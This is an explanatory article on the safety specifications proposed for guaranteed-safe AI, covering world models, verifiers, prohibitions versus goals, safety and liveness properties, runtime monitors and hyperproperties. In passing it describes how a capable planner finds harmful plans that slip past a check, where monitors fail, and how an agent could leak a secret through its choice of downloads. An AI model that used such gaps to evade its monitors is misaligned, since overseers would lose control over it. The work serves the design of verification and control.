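# Kinds of safety properties proposed for guaranteed-safe AI

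## What a safety specification is in guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying an AI system only with a proof, or a sound numerical bound, showing that the system meets a written safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and a common definition. The paper argues that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain, and that testers have to assume test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's goal is to make AI safer in the way that civil engineers made bridges safer. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since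 brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

A safety guarantee needs three things besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world, including what is uncertain. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model describes. The AI can stay a black box, and its developers can train it however they like, as long as the verifier can establish the result. "Safety" here covers the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, which is broader than its technical meaning in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs.

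Two invented systems make this more concrete. One is a controller that schedules batteries and flexible demand (car chargers, cold stores and other loads that can wait) on a regional power grid. Its operator deploys it for 24 hours at a time, and it acts once a second, so each deployment has 86,400 steps. The other is a software agent with a cloud account and a budget of 500 pounds. It can rent machines, run programs, store files and send requests over the internet.

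### The formal definition

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues put the framework into symbols. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the system, $S$ the set of states the world can be in, and $O$ the set of observations the system can receive. For the grid controller, an action is a bundle of charging and discharging orders, and an observation is a round of meter readings. A state includes a good deal that no meter reports, such as the temperature of a buried cable. The definition then has four parts:

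$$\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$$

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$$

$$V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$$

The system chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which takes the whole history of observations and actions up to the latest observation and returns a probability distribution over actions ($\Delta$ stands for "distributions over"). The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state ($\mathcal{P}$ stands for "sets of"). The set has one member if the modellers trust a single distribution, and more if they face Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. Human behaviour is the usual reason for this uncertainty. For example, the grid's modellers may know the range of things a large factory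 could do tomorrow without knowing how likely each is.

The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, where $\Pi$ and $M$ are the sets of all policies and all models. One specification for the grid controller would be

$$\psi(\pi, m) = \sup_{p}\ \Pr\nolimits_{p}(\text{a blackout occurs within 86,400 steps}),$$

where $p$ ranges over every way of resolving the model's uncertainty into definite probabilities. In words, $\psi$ is the worst-case chance of a blackout that the model allows. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates this number and returns a set of values, typically an interval. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible set, which somebody has to choose. Say the permissible set is everything up to 1 in 10,000. If the verifier returns an interval from 0 to 0.00004, the controller may run. An interval from 0 to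 0.0003 keeps it off the grid, although nobody has shown that it is dangerous; the verifier has merely failed to show that it is safe. A verifier may also run indefinitely and narrow its answer as it goes. (The footnote that allows this prints the inclusion between successive answers backwards, so that read literally they would widen.)

The number that $\psi$ assigns depends on the whole policy and the whole model, not on one course of events at a time. A specification can therefore compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, or set a condition on all the system's possible behaviours together, which the reward functions of ordinary machine learning mostly cannot do. The scale also has a maximum and a minimum. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on this because a system that can satisfy its specification completely has no reason to keep seeking a higher score.

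Under the formal definition, any function of the right type counts as a specification, even one that gives every policy a perfect score. The informal definition adds some of the missing substance. It says that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where it can, err toward including too many possibilities.

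### Why outcomes need a world model

Some specifications can be checked without a model of the world. "The controller never orders a battery to discharge above its rated power" constrains only the controller's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can check it by examining the controller alone. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, gives adversarial robustness as an example of this type, which roughly means that small malicious changes to an input should not change the output. Dalrymple adds that no physical kind of safety is of this type. Whether the lights stay on, for example, depends on how the grid responds to the controller's orders, and therefore on demand, the condition of the lines and whether a power station has just tripped. A verifier needs a model of all of these to check whether an order could lead to a blackout.

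The software agent's spending cap of 500 pounds is a condition on outcomes, though it can look like a rule about outputs. A request to start a rented machine doesn't include a total price. The bill depends on the provider's rates, how long the machine runs, and what the agent's programs do after the agent leaves them there. Proving that the agent will stay under the cap therefore requires a model of the billing. If the provider blocks all charges above a limit, the model needs to include only that fact.

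A model can also include variables that nobody observes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. No sensor measures this judgment, but a specification could refer to it. However, a specification cannot refer to anything the model leaves out. If the grid model has no variable for patients on home ventilators, no specification written over that model can protect them.

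An obvious objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Proponents reply that the model should include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit so that a regulator can dispute them. These are fair points. Proponents also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans, this would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing because people may not be able to read and audit a model inside a capable AI, and the guarantee depends on auditing.

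### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The examples for the software agent in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | Kind of specification | What it could be for the software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The owner hands over the account |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses safety by intuition and preference | Reviewers read the logs and flag what troubles them |
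| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not damage other people's systems", as a second AI model applies it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specification of limited properties | Total charges never exceed 500 pounds |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with learned neural components standing for some human concepts | No file that a trained classifier marks as personal leaves the account |
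| 5 | Many parts that an AI writes and people audit | Several hundred access rules that an AI drafted and engineers checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specification of comprehensive properties | The chance that the agent harms anyone stays below a stated bound |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Nobody has written one |

The levels are ordered by how much safety each would bring if it worked, which is far from assured. Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, such as requiring a robot to avoid collisions with at least a given probability or a drone to stay inside a safe region. Some proponents consider several others easily achievable, including a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A level 6 specification of harm would cover far more, but it depends on definitions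 that philosophers still dispute and on a model detailed enough to apply them.

One way to bridge the gap is to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually tracks harm. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A proxy that works well for a weak system may fail under a strong planner, because the planner searches for the cases where the proxy no longer tracks harm. A sound level 3 cap can therefore be more useful than a level 6 formula that misses some harmful cases.

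A safety specification is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for one of its components. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision, so they can write a specification for the whole car without writing one for its vision system. Similarly, a power grid's operator can specify the range in which the grid's frequency must stay without defining a good demand forecast.

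The eight applications sketched in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" show how far practice still is from level 6. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for a climate-engineering agent is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. These are aims in prose, and most of the work of specifying them is turning them into a function with values between 0 and 1.

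### The kinds of property and where they come from

The proposals for what a specification should contain fall into six kinds.

- A cap on the probability of harm limits how likely the system is to cause a defined injury or loss within a stated period.
- A boundary property forbids the system to breach what separates a person, or another protected system, from its surroundings.
- A reversibility property requires that people can still get back to an acceptable state, within a stated time and cost, from every state the system may bring about.
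- Limits on resources and power restrict what the system may spend, acquire or come to control.
- Guaranteed stopping means that the system ceases to act by a set time or on command.
- Operating limits confine the system to a region of measured conditions, with a simpler backup controller to take over near the edge.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several of these. Their definition of a guarantee includes probability bounds, and an appendix sketches a causal definition of harm that builds on earlier work by Joseph Halpern, a co-author, and others. For stopping a system, they describe chips that work only for a limited time, which they call "mortal", and chips with a remote kill switch. They also advise deploying a system for a finite period and shutting it down at the end unless it passes verification again. Their self-driving car example has monitors that check whether the model's assumptions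 still hold on the road, and a backup system with its own smaller specification in case they do not. Geofencing, another operating limit they discuss, makes hardware work only inside a set area. On resources, they offer little beyond legal caps on computing power in a data centre.

The 2024 paper also describes "conservative" properties, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Its example is an AI with no incentive to influence any part of the external world. Applied literally, this property would rule out the grid controller, whose job is to influence the grid. Reversibility and limits on power come mostly from research on a milder requirement, that a system do its task while changing little else. This research includes Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's *Low impact artificial intelligences* (2017), which the 2024 paper lists among its references.

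The idea of boundaries, by contrast, developed on internet forums. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* traces it to a series of posts that Andrew Critch began in July 2022. His October post defined boundaries mathematically. In December 2022 Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which conjectured that a set of prohibitions humans can understand would be enough to make existential safety likely. Boundaries became his leading candidate for specifying those prohibitions. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a February 2024 dialogue, Chris Lakin suggested to him that the hope was to find the important boundaries in the world and somehow protect them, which would achieve much, though not all, of what "safety" means in AI safety.

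### The ARIA programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59m to a programme to build such systems. In the original thesis of February 2024, Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only within proven limits, and named balancing electricity grids as a possible demonstration. In November 2025 the agency dropped the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18m. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page records that the agency also dropped the planned second phase, on applications to physical infrastructure, and that Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. The thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the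 £18m into verification tools and makes cybersecurity the initial focus, with energy dispatch still listed as a possible application. The agency has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, and its funding call invites more teams to build software components with machine-checked security proofs. The idea of a specification has hardly changed. Ammann still describes specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic (a notation for conditions that unfold over time) and as counterfactual queries, and her example is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows theory teams in Oxford, York and Birmingham still working on the mathematics as of September 2026.

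## Deciding to forbid harm instead of specifying goals

Whoever writes a specification has to decide early whether to describe what the system should achieve or only what it must not do. Much of the AI safety literature does the first, using a reward function, a formula that scores what happens so that a higher score is always better. For the grid controller, the formula would have to weigh cheap electricity against clean electricity, one household's comfort against a factory's output, and a slight risk to a hospital against all of these. A more general system would need a formula covering nearly everything people care about, and nobody has written one.

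Learning the formula from people's behaviour is also difficult. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, most kinds of data fit more than one reward function, and collecting more of the same data never settles which is right. A household may charge its car at night because it wants low prices or low emissions, or because that is when everyone is asleep, and its charging records look the same in each case. The learned formula also depends heavily on what researchers assume about how choices reflect preferences, and it is usually too opaque to audit.

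In his December 2022 post on an open agency architecture, Dalrymple proposes specifying only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. He calls this "de-pessimizing" and doesn't expect it to produce a good future by itself. It would give people time to work out, at less risk, what they want from a powerful AI. The prohibitions would therefore have to hold only until someone finds a better solution, and Dalrymple is optimistic about finding some that would last a few weeks.

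His analogy is that someone who knows very little about music can still be confident that a concert won't damage their ears if the sound level stays below 80 decibels. Setting that limit requires knowing how loud a sound must be to do damage, and checking it requires a meter where the listeners are. So a specification writer who forbids harm still needs knowledge, though in this case it is much easier to get than a formula for good music.

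### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The plan rests on a conjecture that Dalrymple named the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with permission and obligation). It concerns features of finite trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible sequence of world states over time. Each feature is a function

$$f_i : \{\text{finite trajectories}\} \to (-\infty, 0],$$

so 0 is the best possible value and there is no limit to how far the value can fall. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of such features that humans can understand and that meets two conditions:

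- If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- It is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the features to 0 using scientifically accessible technologies.

Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its prospects. The hearing limit is easy to write as a feature of this kind. If $L_t$ is the sound level in decibels at time $t$, then

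$$f(\tau) = \min\left(0,\ 80 - \max_t L_t\right).$$

A concert that peaks at 74 decibels scores 0, and so does a silent evening. One that peaks at 95 scores −15.

Each added prohibition makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. For example, a ban on all new machines might keep humanity safe from AI, but nobody could bring it about. The hypothesis is that some list of prohibitions is strict enough to meet the first condition and loose enough to meet the second. Whether any list proposed so far is strict enough is a separate question, and answering it requires going through the ways a catastrophe could happen.

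Dalrymple was optimistic largely because of progress by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant towards a mathematical account of boundaries, his candidate for the content of the prohibitions. He thought it plausible that a natural property $Q$ lies somewhere in this chain:

$$\text{everything humanity would endorse on reflection} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the AI does not kill everyone}$$

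The left-hand end is shorthand for coherent extrapolated volition, a term from earlier AI safety writing for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. $Q$ requires less than that but more than bare survival. The two ends are morally very far apart, so he expected to find something simple between them.

### Why the features must be satisfiable

Suppose the grid controller's owners reward it with one point for every megawatt-hour it holds in reserve, with no upper limit. A capable planner would always have a reason to acquire another battery and to avoid being switched off, since an idle controller adds nothing to the reserve. If the owners instead ask for at least 200 megawatt-hours at every step and penalize only the shortfall, the penalty falls to 0 at 200 and the controller gains nothing by holding more.

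Dalrymple and colleagues therefore accept reward functions as specifications only if they are bounded. (The features of 2022 have no lower limit, while the specifications of 2024 lie between 0 and 1. The difference is harmless, since $e^{f}$ turns a value of the first kind into one of the second.)

The score must not only be bounded but also have a maximum that the system can reach, which is why the hypothesis includes a feasibility condition. If $R$ is the reserve, the score $R/(1+R)$ never reaches its bound of 1. It keeps rising as $R$ grows, so the controller has the same reason to acquire batteries as before.

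Even then, uncertainty can bring the pressure back. The controller's meters might be wrong, so there is always some chance that it holds less than 200 megawatt-hours. A system built to *maximise* the probability of meeting its specification would always have a reason to acquire another battery or meter, for example to raise that probability from 99.99% to 99.999%. The permissible set removes this reason by setting a threshold. If the limit for blackouts is 1 in 10,000, a policy with a 1 in 20,000 chance qualifies just as well as one with a chance of 1 in a million. Developers lose this advantage if they train the system to maximise the specification's score.

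### The price of conservative predicates

Even a narrow idea such as "does not damage other people's computers" can be hard to define exactly. A specification writer can instead use a conservative predicate, which rules out some safe behaviour along with the unsafe. For example, the predicate could require the software agent to send no requests outside its own account. An agent that obeys cannot attack anyone's server over the internet, but it also cannot read a manual online or download a library.

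The loss is simple to write down. Let $G$ be the set of policies that are in fact safe, $C$ the smaller set that the conservative predicate allows, and $U(\pi)$ the usefulness of a policy $\pi$. The cost is

$$\max_{\pi \in G} U(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in C} U(\pi),$$

which is never negative, because everything in $C$ is also in $G$. Nobody can usually calculate the first term, since anyone who could mark out $G$ would have no need of $C$. The cost can be very high. Some of the conservative properties that Dalrymple and colleagues mention would leave an AI with no incentive even to find out anything about the external world, which would be an odd quality in a research assistant.

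Dalrymple accepts a drawback of this kind in his own plan. He wrote that a specification built on boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but it probably couldn't ensure that nobody dies of cancer, because a cancer is inside the boundary that the AI has to respect. People would surely endorse curing cancer on reflection, so if $Q$ rules out an AI that does so, the first arrow in the chain above fails unless $Q$ makes an exception for consent.

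Blocking unsafe actions can also reduce an agent's usefulness more than one would expect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on formal verification for agents built on language models, emphasizes an experiment on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to carry out transactions. The checker intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. The review calls this the "verifier tax". The experiment is a single study, though two later benchmarks show the same pattern. A blocked agent still has to find an acceptable way to finish its task, and a list of prohibitions doesn't help it find one.

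### Goodhart's law and the search for loopholes

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard objection to replacing harm with something measurable. It applies slightly differently to goals and prohibitions. A system optimizes the proxy directly if it is a goal, but if it is a prohibition, the pressure on it comes from the task, because the system searches for the most useful plan that still passes the check.

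Some invented numbers show why a stronger planner makes this worse. Say that 1 in 1,000 of the plans that pass the check are harmful, and that the harmful ones happen to do best at the task because they cut a corner that the check misses. A weak planner that considers 10 plans at random has about a 1% chance of coming across a harmful one:

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.01.$$

A planner that considers 10,000 plans has a chance above 99.99% of finding a harmful one, and it will choose a harmful plan whenever it finds one. The specification is the same in both cases. A formal proof doesn't help, since it would only confirm that the chosen plan passes the check.

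This is a serious problem for any plan to constrain a very capable system with a short list of proxies. Dalrymple's restriction to bounded tasks partly addresses it. A system that has to supply a town with a fixed amount of clean water can stop searching at the first plan that passes the check and delivers the water. If its operators ask for as much water as possible, it has a reason to keep searching, and it will probably reach plans that the check gets wrong. Bounding the prohibitions is therefore not enough if the task is open-ended.

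### Whether "harm" brings the hard concepts back

The decibel limit may make prohibition look easy because hearing damage is an unusually simple harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

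One of Dalrymple's readers gave a worse example, in which AI-driven persuasion leaves everyone effectively insane. To forbid that, a specification would have to distinguish arguments that mislead people from arguments that enlighten them. The reader doubted that anyone could do this without first formalising human values or settling what good philosophical reasoning is. Dalrymple replied that in his plan the powerful AI only submits evidence that a proposed policy, a much smaller neural network, meets the specification in the world model, and never argues about values. People settle the moral questions beforehand, while drafting the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are. The world model would also leave human behaviour largely uncertain, so the AI could not plan around people's exact reactions to what it tells them. Dalrymple concedes that somebody could deliberately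 add a detailed model of those reactions, which he treats as misuse. His reply works reasonably well for an AI that designs a water system, but it is little use for a chatbot, because a chatbot's purpose is to talk to people.

For many other systems, engineers can define harm narrowly enough for the job. A specification for automated drug research could limit how dangerous a molecule may be as a pathogen or toxin, without a general theory of injury. The case for specifying the behaviour of a whole car, rather than its ability to recognise pedestrians, draws on a 2022 paper by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues. They also proposed extending the proof to the parts by having software work out what each component must do for the whole to be safe. For example, a car that travels at 50 kilometres per hour, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop.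 Its vision system must therefore report any obstacle in its path before the car gets that close, which is a definite requirement that doesn't mention pedestrians. The method depends on the harm being a physical event that engineers can describe from outside the system, which is true of collisions and blackouts but much less true of manipulation.

### Paralysis and the safety of rule-following

A prohibition can also be too strict to permit any action. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen set out an argument of this kind in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), which is about human morality. Someone who drives to the shops slightly changes the timing of other people's days. This affects which children those people later conceive, and over the centuries it affects who lives and what happens to them. The trip will therefore cause many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent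 about as many. Many moral theories give more weight to harm that a person does than to harm that the person prevents. If an action causes $h$ expected harms and prevents $h$, and harms done count $w$ times as much, where $w > 1$, the balance is

$$-wh + h = -(w-1)h < 0.$$

When $h$ is large, no ordinary benefit of the trip can make up for this, and the safest course is to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find that conclusion absurd. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept demanding duties to improve the long-run future.

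A specification that forbade every action with any chance of harming anyone would also prevent the grid controller from issuing any orders, since each order carries some tiny risk. The batteries would stand idle while the grid went out of balance. If the specification counted harm from inaction too, no policy could satisfy it.

The proposals for guaranteed-safe AI avoid this paralysis by allowing a small probability of harm and covering a limited period, so effects on who is born next century fall outside a 24-hour deployment. They can also compare the total chance of a blackout with and without the controller, which weighs harm caused the same as harm prevented. These are reasonable answers, but each has a drawback. Harm after the deadline doesn't count, and a comparison of totals would let the controller shift risk from one town to another. A specification writer who finds that unacceptable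 has to protect each town separately, and the more parties the specification protects this way, the closer it comes to paralysis again.

William D'Alessandro raises a different doubt in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). He argues that an advanced AI following standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, need not be especially safe, even though so many of deontology's rules forbid harm. Moral behaviour and safe behaviour can differ, he argues, and we should prefer safety where the two conflict. This is a good argument against copying rules from moral philosophy and expecting safety to follow. It has less force against Dalrymple's hypothesis, despite the word "deontic", because a list of prohibitions passes that hypothesis's test if following it makes existential safety likely, even if the list isn't a correct account of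 right and wrong.

### How tractable specification is in practice

Software engineers have long dealt with the difference between a narrow ban and a full description of what a program should do. Mike Dodds describes it in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), an essay from the formal verification company Galois. The compiler for the programming language Rust can guarantee that a program will not generate memory errors, whatever else the program does. But nobody has a formal specification of a web browser, and Dodds thinks there is reason to believe that nobody could write a precise and coherent one. He suggests that useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about, describe what happens at a clear boundary between a system and its surroundings, have broad agreement behind them, and change little as the system evolves. The decibel limit does well on all of these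 criteria, while "no harm to humans" does badly on most of them, especially agreement.

Dodds also proposes that once a good specification exists, verifying a system is expensive rather than difficult. That expense has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. They concern software, where engineers can say fairly exactly what counts as a violation, so they are evidence for narrow bans but not much evidence about harm in general. Narrow bans can still be very valuable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that securing only what people can formally define would substantially reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit the systems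 around it.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that automatic translations from ordinary to formal language are mostly well-formed but often wrong in meaning. For example, an operator might ask that a battery's charge never fall below 20% during the evening peak, and receive a formula requiring only that it be above 20% at some point in the evening. A verifier could correctly prove that the formula holds, and the battery could still run out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to look for cases where two candidate specifications differ. Here, the AI could show the operator an evening when the battery is at 25% at six o'clock and empty by seven, so the operator could see which formula was wrong without reading any logic.

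## Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

In the battery example, a reading of 19% at half past six permanently violates the operator's requirement. It doesn't violate the mistranslated formula, because the battery may still recharge. Requirements therefore differ in the evidence needed to show that a system has violated them, and this determines whether a monitor, a test or only a proof can check them. It helps to identify a requirement's class before writing the formula.

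### Bad things and good things

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in 1977. A safety property means that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property means that some good thing eventually does. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined liveness and slightly revised the definition of safety. They treat a trajectory as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of trajectories. A system has the property if all its possible trajectories are in the set.

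Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a trajectory $\sigma$, and let $\beta$ range over all infinite sequences of states. Then $P$ is a safety property if every trajectory outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$, however bad, has some continuation that meets the requirement:

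$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"No battery ever exceeds its rated temperature" is a safety property, since a single reading above the limit shows a violation. "Every customer who loses power eventually gets it back" is a liveness property, since the power could still return after a week-long outage. The definition of liveness allows any continuation, including ones that no real grid could produce, such as a burnt-out transformer that starts working again. Whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property therefore depends only on the requirement, not on the system that has to meet it. "Safety" has a broader meaning in guaranteed-safe AI, so a safety specification may well contain liveness properties.

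### Temporal operators

Three operators of temporal logic cover most of what a specification writer needs.

- $\Box\, p$ means that $p$ always holds. For example, $\Box(49.5 \le f \le 50.5)$ requires the grid's frequency $f$, in hertz, to stay inside a band at every step.
- $\Diamond\, p$ means that $p$ eventually holds. $\Diamond(\text{reserve full})$ requires the controller to fill the reserve battery at some time or other.
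- $\Diamond_{\le t}\, p$ means that $p$ holds within $t$ seconds. $\Box(\text{fault} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5}\ \text{line isolated})$ requires the controller to isolate a faulty line within five seconds of every fault.

The order of the operators matters. $\Box\Diamond(\text{reserve full})$ requires the reserve to be full infinitely often, while $\Diamond\Box(\text{reserve full})$ requires it to stay full from some moment on, so nobody could draw on it after that.

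### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements belong to neither class. For example, the requirement that a hospital run on its battery until mains power returns combines a safety property, that the battery doesn't fail before mains power returns, with a liveness property, that mains power eventually returns. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

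Their proof uses topology, but there is a direct version. Given $P$, let $\bar P$ be the set of trajectories whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in $P$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Let $L$ contain everything in $P$ and everything outside $\bar P$. A trajectory that is in both $\bar P$ and $L$ must be in $P$, so

$$P = \bar P \cap L.$$

It remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has a continuation in $L$. If a finite beginning has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is also in $L$. If it has none, all its continuations are outside $\bar P$ and therefore in $L$.

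The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, a verifier looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, it looks for a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of customers still without power.

Requiring several safety properties at once always produces another safety property. The same is not true of liveness properties. For example, "the breaker eventually stays open for good" and "the breaker eventually stays closed for good" can each still come true after any beginning, but no trajectory satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider showed that any property of a system with at least two states, including a simple prohibition, is the intersection of two liveness properties. A list of things that should eventually happen can therefore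 forbid more than its writer intended.

### Adding a deadline

A controller that has left a street without power for a month hasn't yet broken a requirement to restore it eventually, and it won't have broken it after another month either. With a deadline of one hour, the requirement becomes

$$\Box(\text{outage} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 3600}\ \text{power restored}),$$

which is a safety property. An hour after an unrepaired outage began, the trajectory has a beginning that nothing can repair, and any monitor with a clock can detect this. Some related requirements need a richer notation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the *rate* of false alarms over a rolling window, which ordinary temporal logic cannot express directly because it has no arithmetic.

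The grid controller's deployment ends after 86,400 steps. By the last step, the controller has either met a given condition on its trajectory or failed to, so every such condition is technically a safety property. But a requirement to restore power by the last step could still leave a street that lost power at nine in the morning without it for the rest of the deployment. The requirement needs an earlier deadline to be useful.

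Time limits also affect what a verifier can prove in advance. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads an AI's programs and decides which may run. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem. In general, a gatekeeper can confirm every violation of a prohibition by watching long enough, but no procedure can confirm every program that complies. If the requirement is that the program eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm every program that complies, and none can confirm every program that doesn't. A limit on the number of steps makes each of these questions decidable, but a gatekeeper that is always right must then take nearly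 that many steps to judge some programs.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that they are rare unless somebody constructs them on purpose. Guaranteed-safe AI can avoid the impossibility by rejecting any system the verifier fails to prove safe, although this means rejecting some safe systems too.

### What a monitor can enforce

Firewalls and operating systems' access controls monitor a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has information about only one run, so each run must pass or fail on its own. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any requirement that meets these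 conditions is a safety property.

For the software agent, a monitor with only two states can enforce "send nothing after reading a private file". It changes state when the agent reads a private file, and from then on it stops the agent if it tries to send anything. The difficult part is deciding what counts as sending. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the definition must include them all.

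A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. If a street may be dark for at most an hour, a monitor can detect a violation but cannot prevent it by halting the controller, because time keeps passing. Schneider points out that if the limit were a number of program steps instead of seconds, halting the program would prevent the violation. Later researchers generalized this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. On the grid, a monitor can prevent the controller's orders but can only observe the weather, faults and the passage of time.

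Other researchers studied monitors that can suppress a system's actions and insert their own, and proved that these can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose the software agent must eventually shut down every machine it rents. A monitor that can only halt the agent might leave the machines running, but one that can send shutdown requests could turn them off itself. The method works only if the monitor can bring about the required outcome, so it can't guarantee that a broken power line is eventually repaired.

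Editing can also make a blocked agent more useful. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the policy forbids a call, the software either tells the agent which rule it broke and gives a hint, or searches for a similar call that keeps the user's intent and proves that the policy allows it. On the benchmark τ²-bench, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Feedback did not significantly change the agents' success rate, which is more encouraging than the "verifier tax" in earlier experiments. However, the models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

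When a liveness property has no deadline, the alternative to editing is to check the whole plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that works as a junior security analyst. It checks for plans that open an incident ticket and never resolve or escalate it, and for plans that disconnect a machine before a human has approved.

### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose the software agent's account holds a sealed bid, and nobody outside may learn whether the bid is above a million pounds. The agent downloads one public library if it is and a different one if it isn't. Either download is harmless by itself, so a reviewer who reads the log of one run will find nothing wrong. The leak shows only when a run where the bid is above a million pounds is compared with a run where it isn't.

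Noninterference is the requirement that secrets make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give several versions, and the simplest compares pairs of trajectories. If $T$ is the set of all the system's possible trajectories, then

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad t_0 =_L t'_0 \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'.$$

Here $=_L$ means that two starting states look the same to the outsider, and $\approx_L$ means that two whole trajectories do. Two runs that differ only in a secret at the start must therefore look alike throughout. Some definitions of "look alike" ignore timing, so an agent that satisfies one of them could still leak the bid by pausing before a download.

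Noninterference is a hyperproperty, a property of the whole set $T$ of a system's possible trajectories. An ordinary property $P$ is a set of trajectories, and a system satisfies it if $T \subseteq P$. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of *sets* of trajectories, and a system satisfies it if $T \in \mathbf{H}$.

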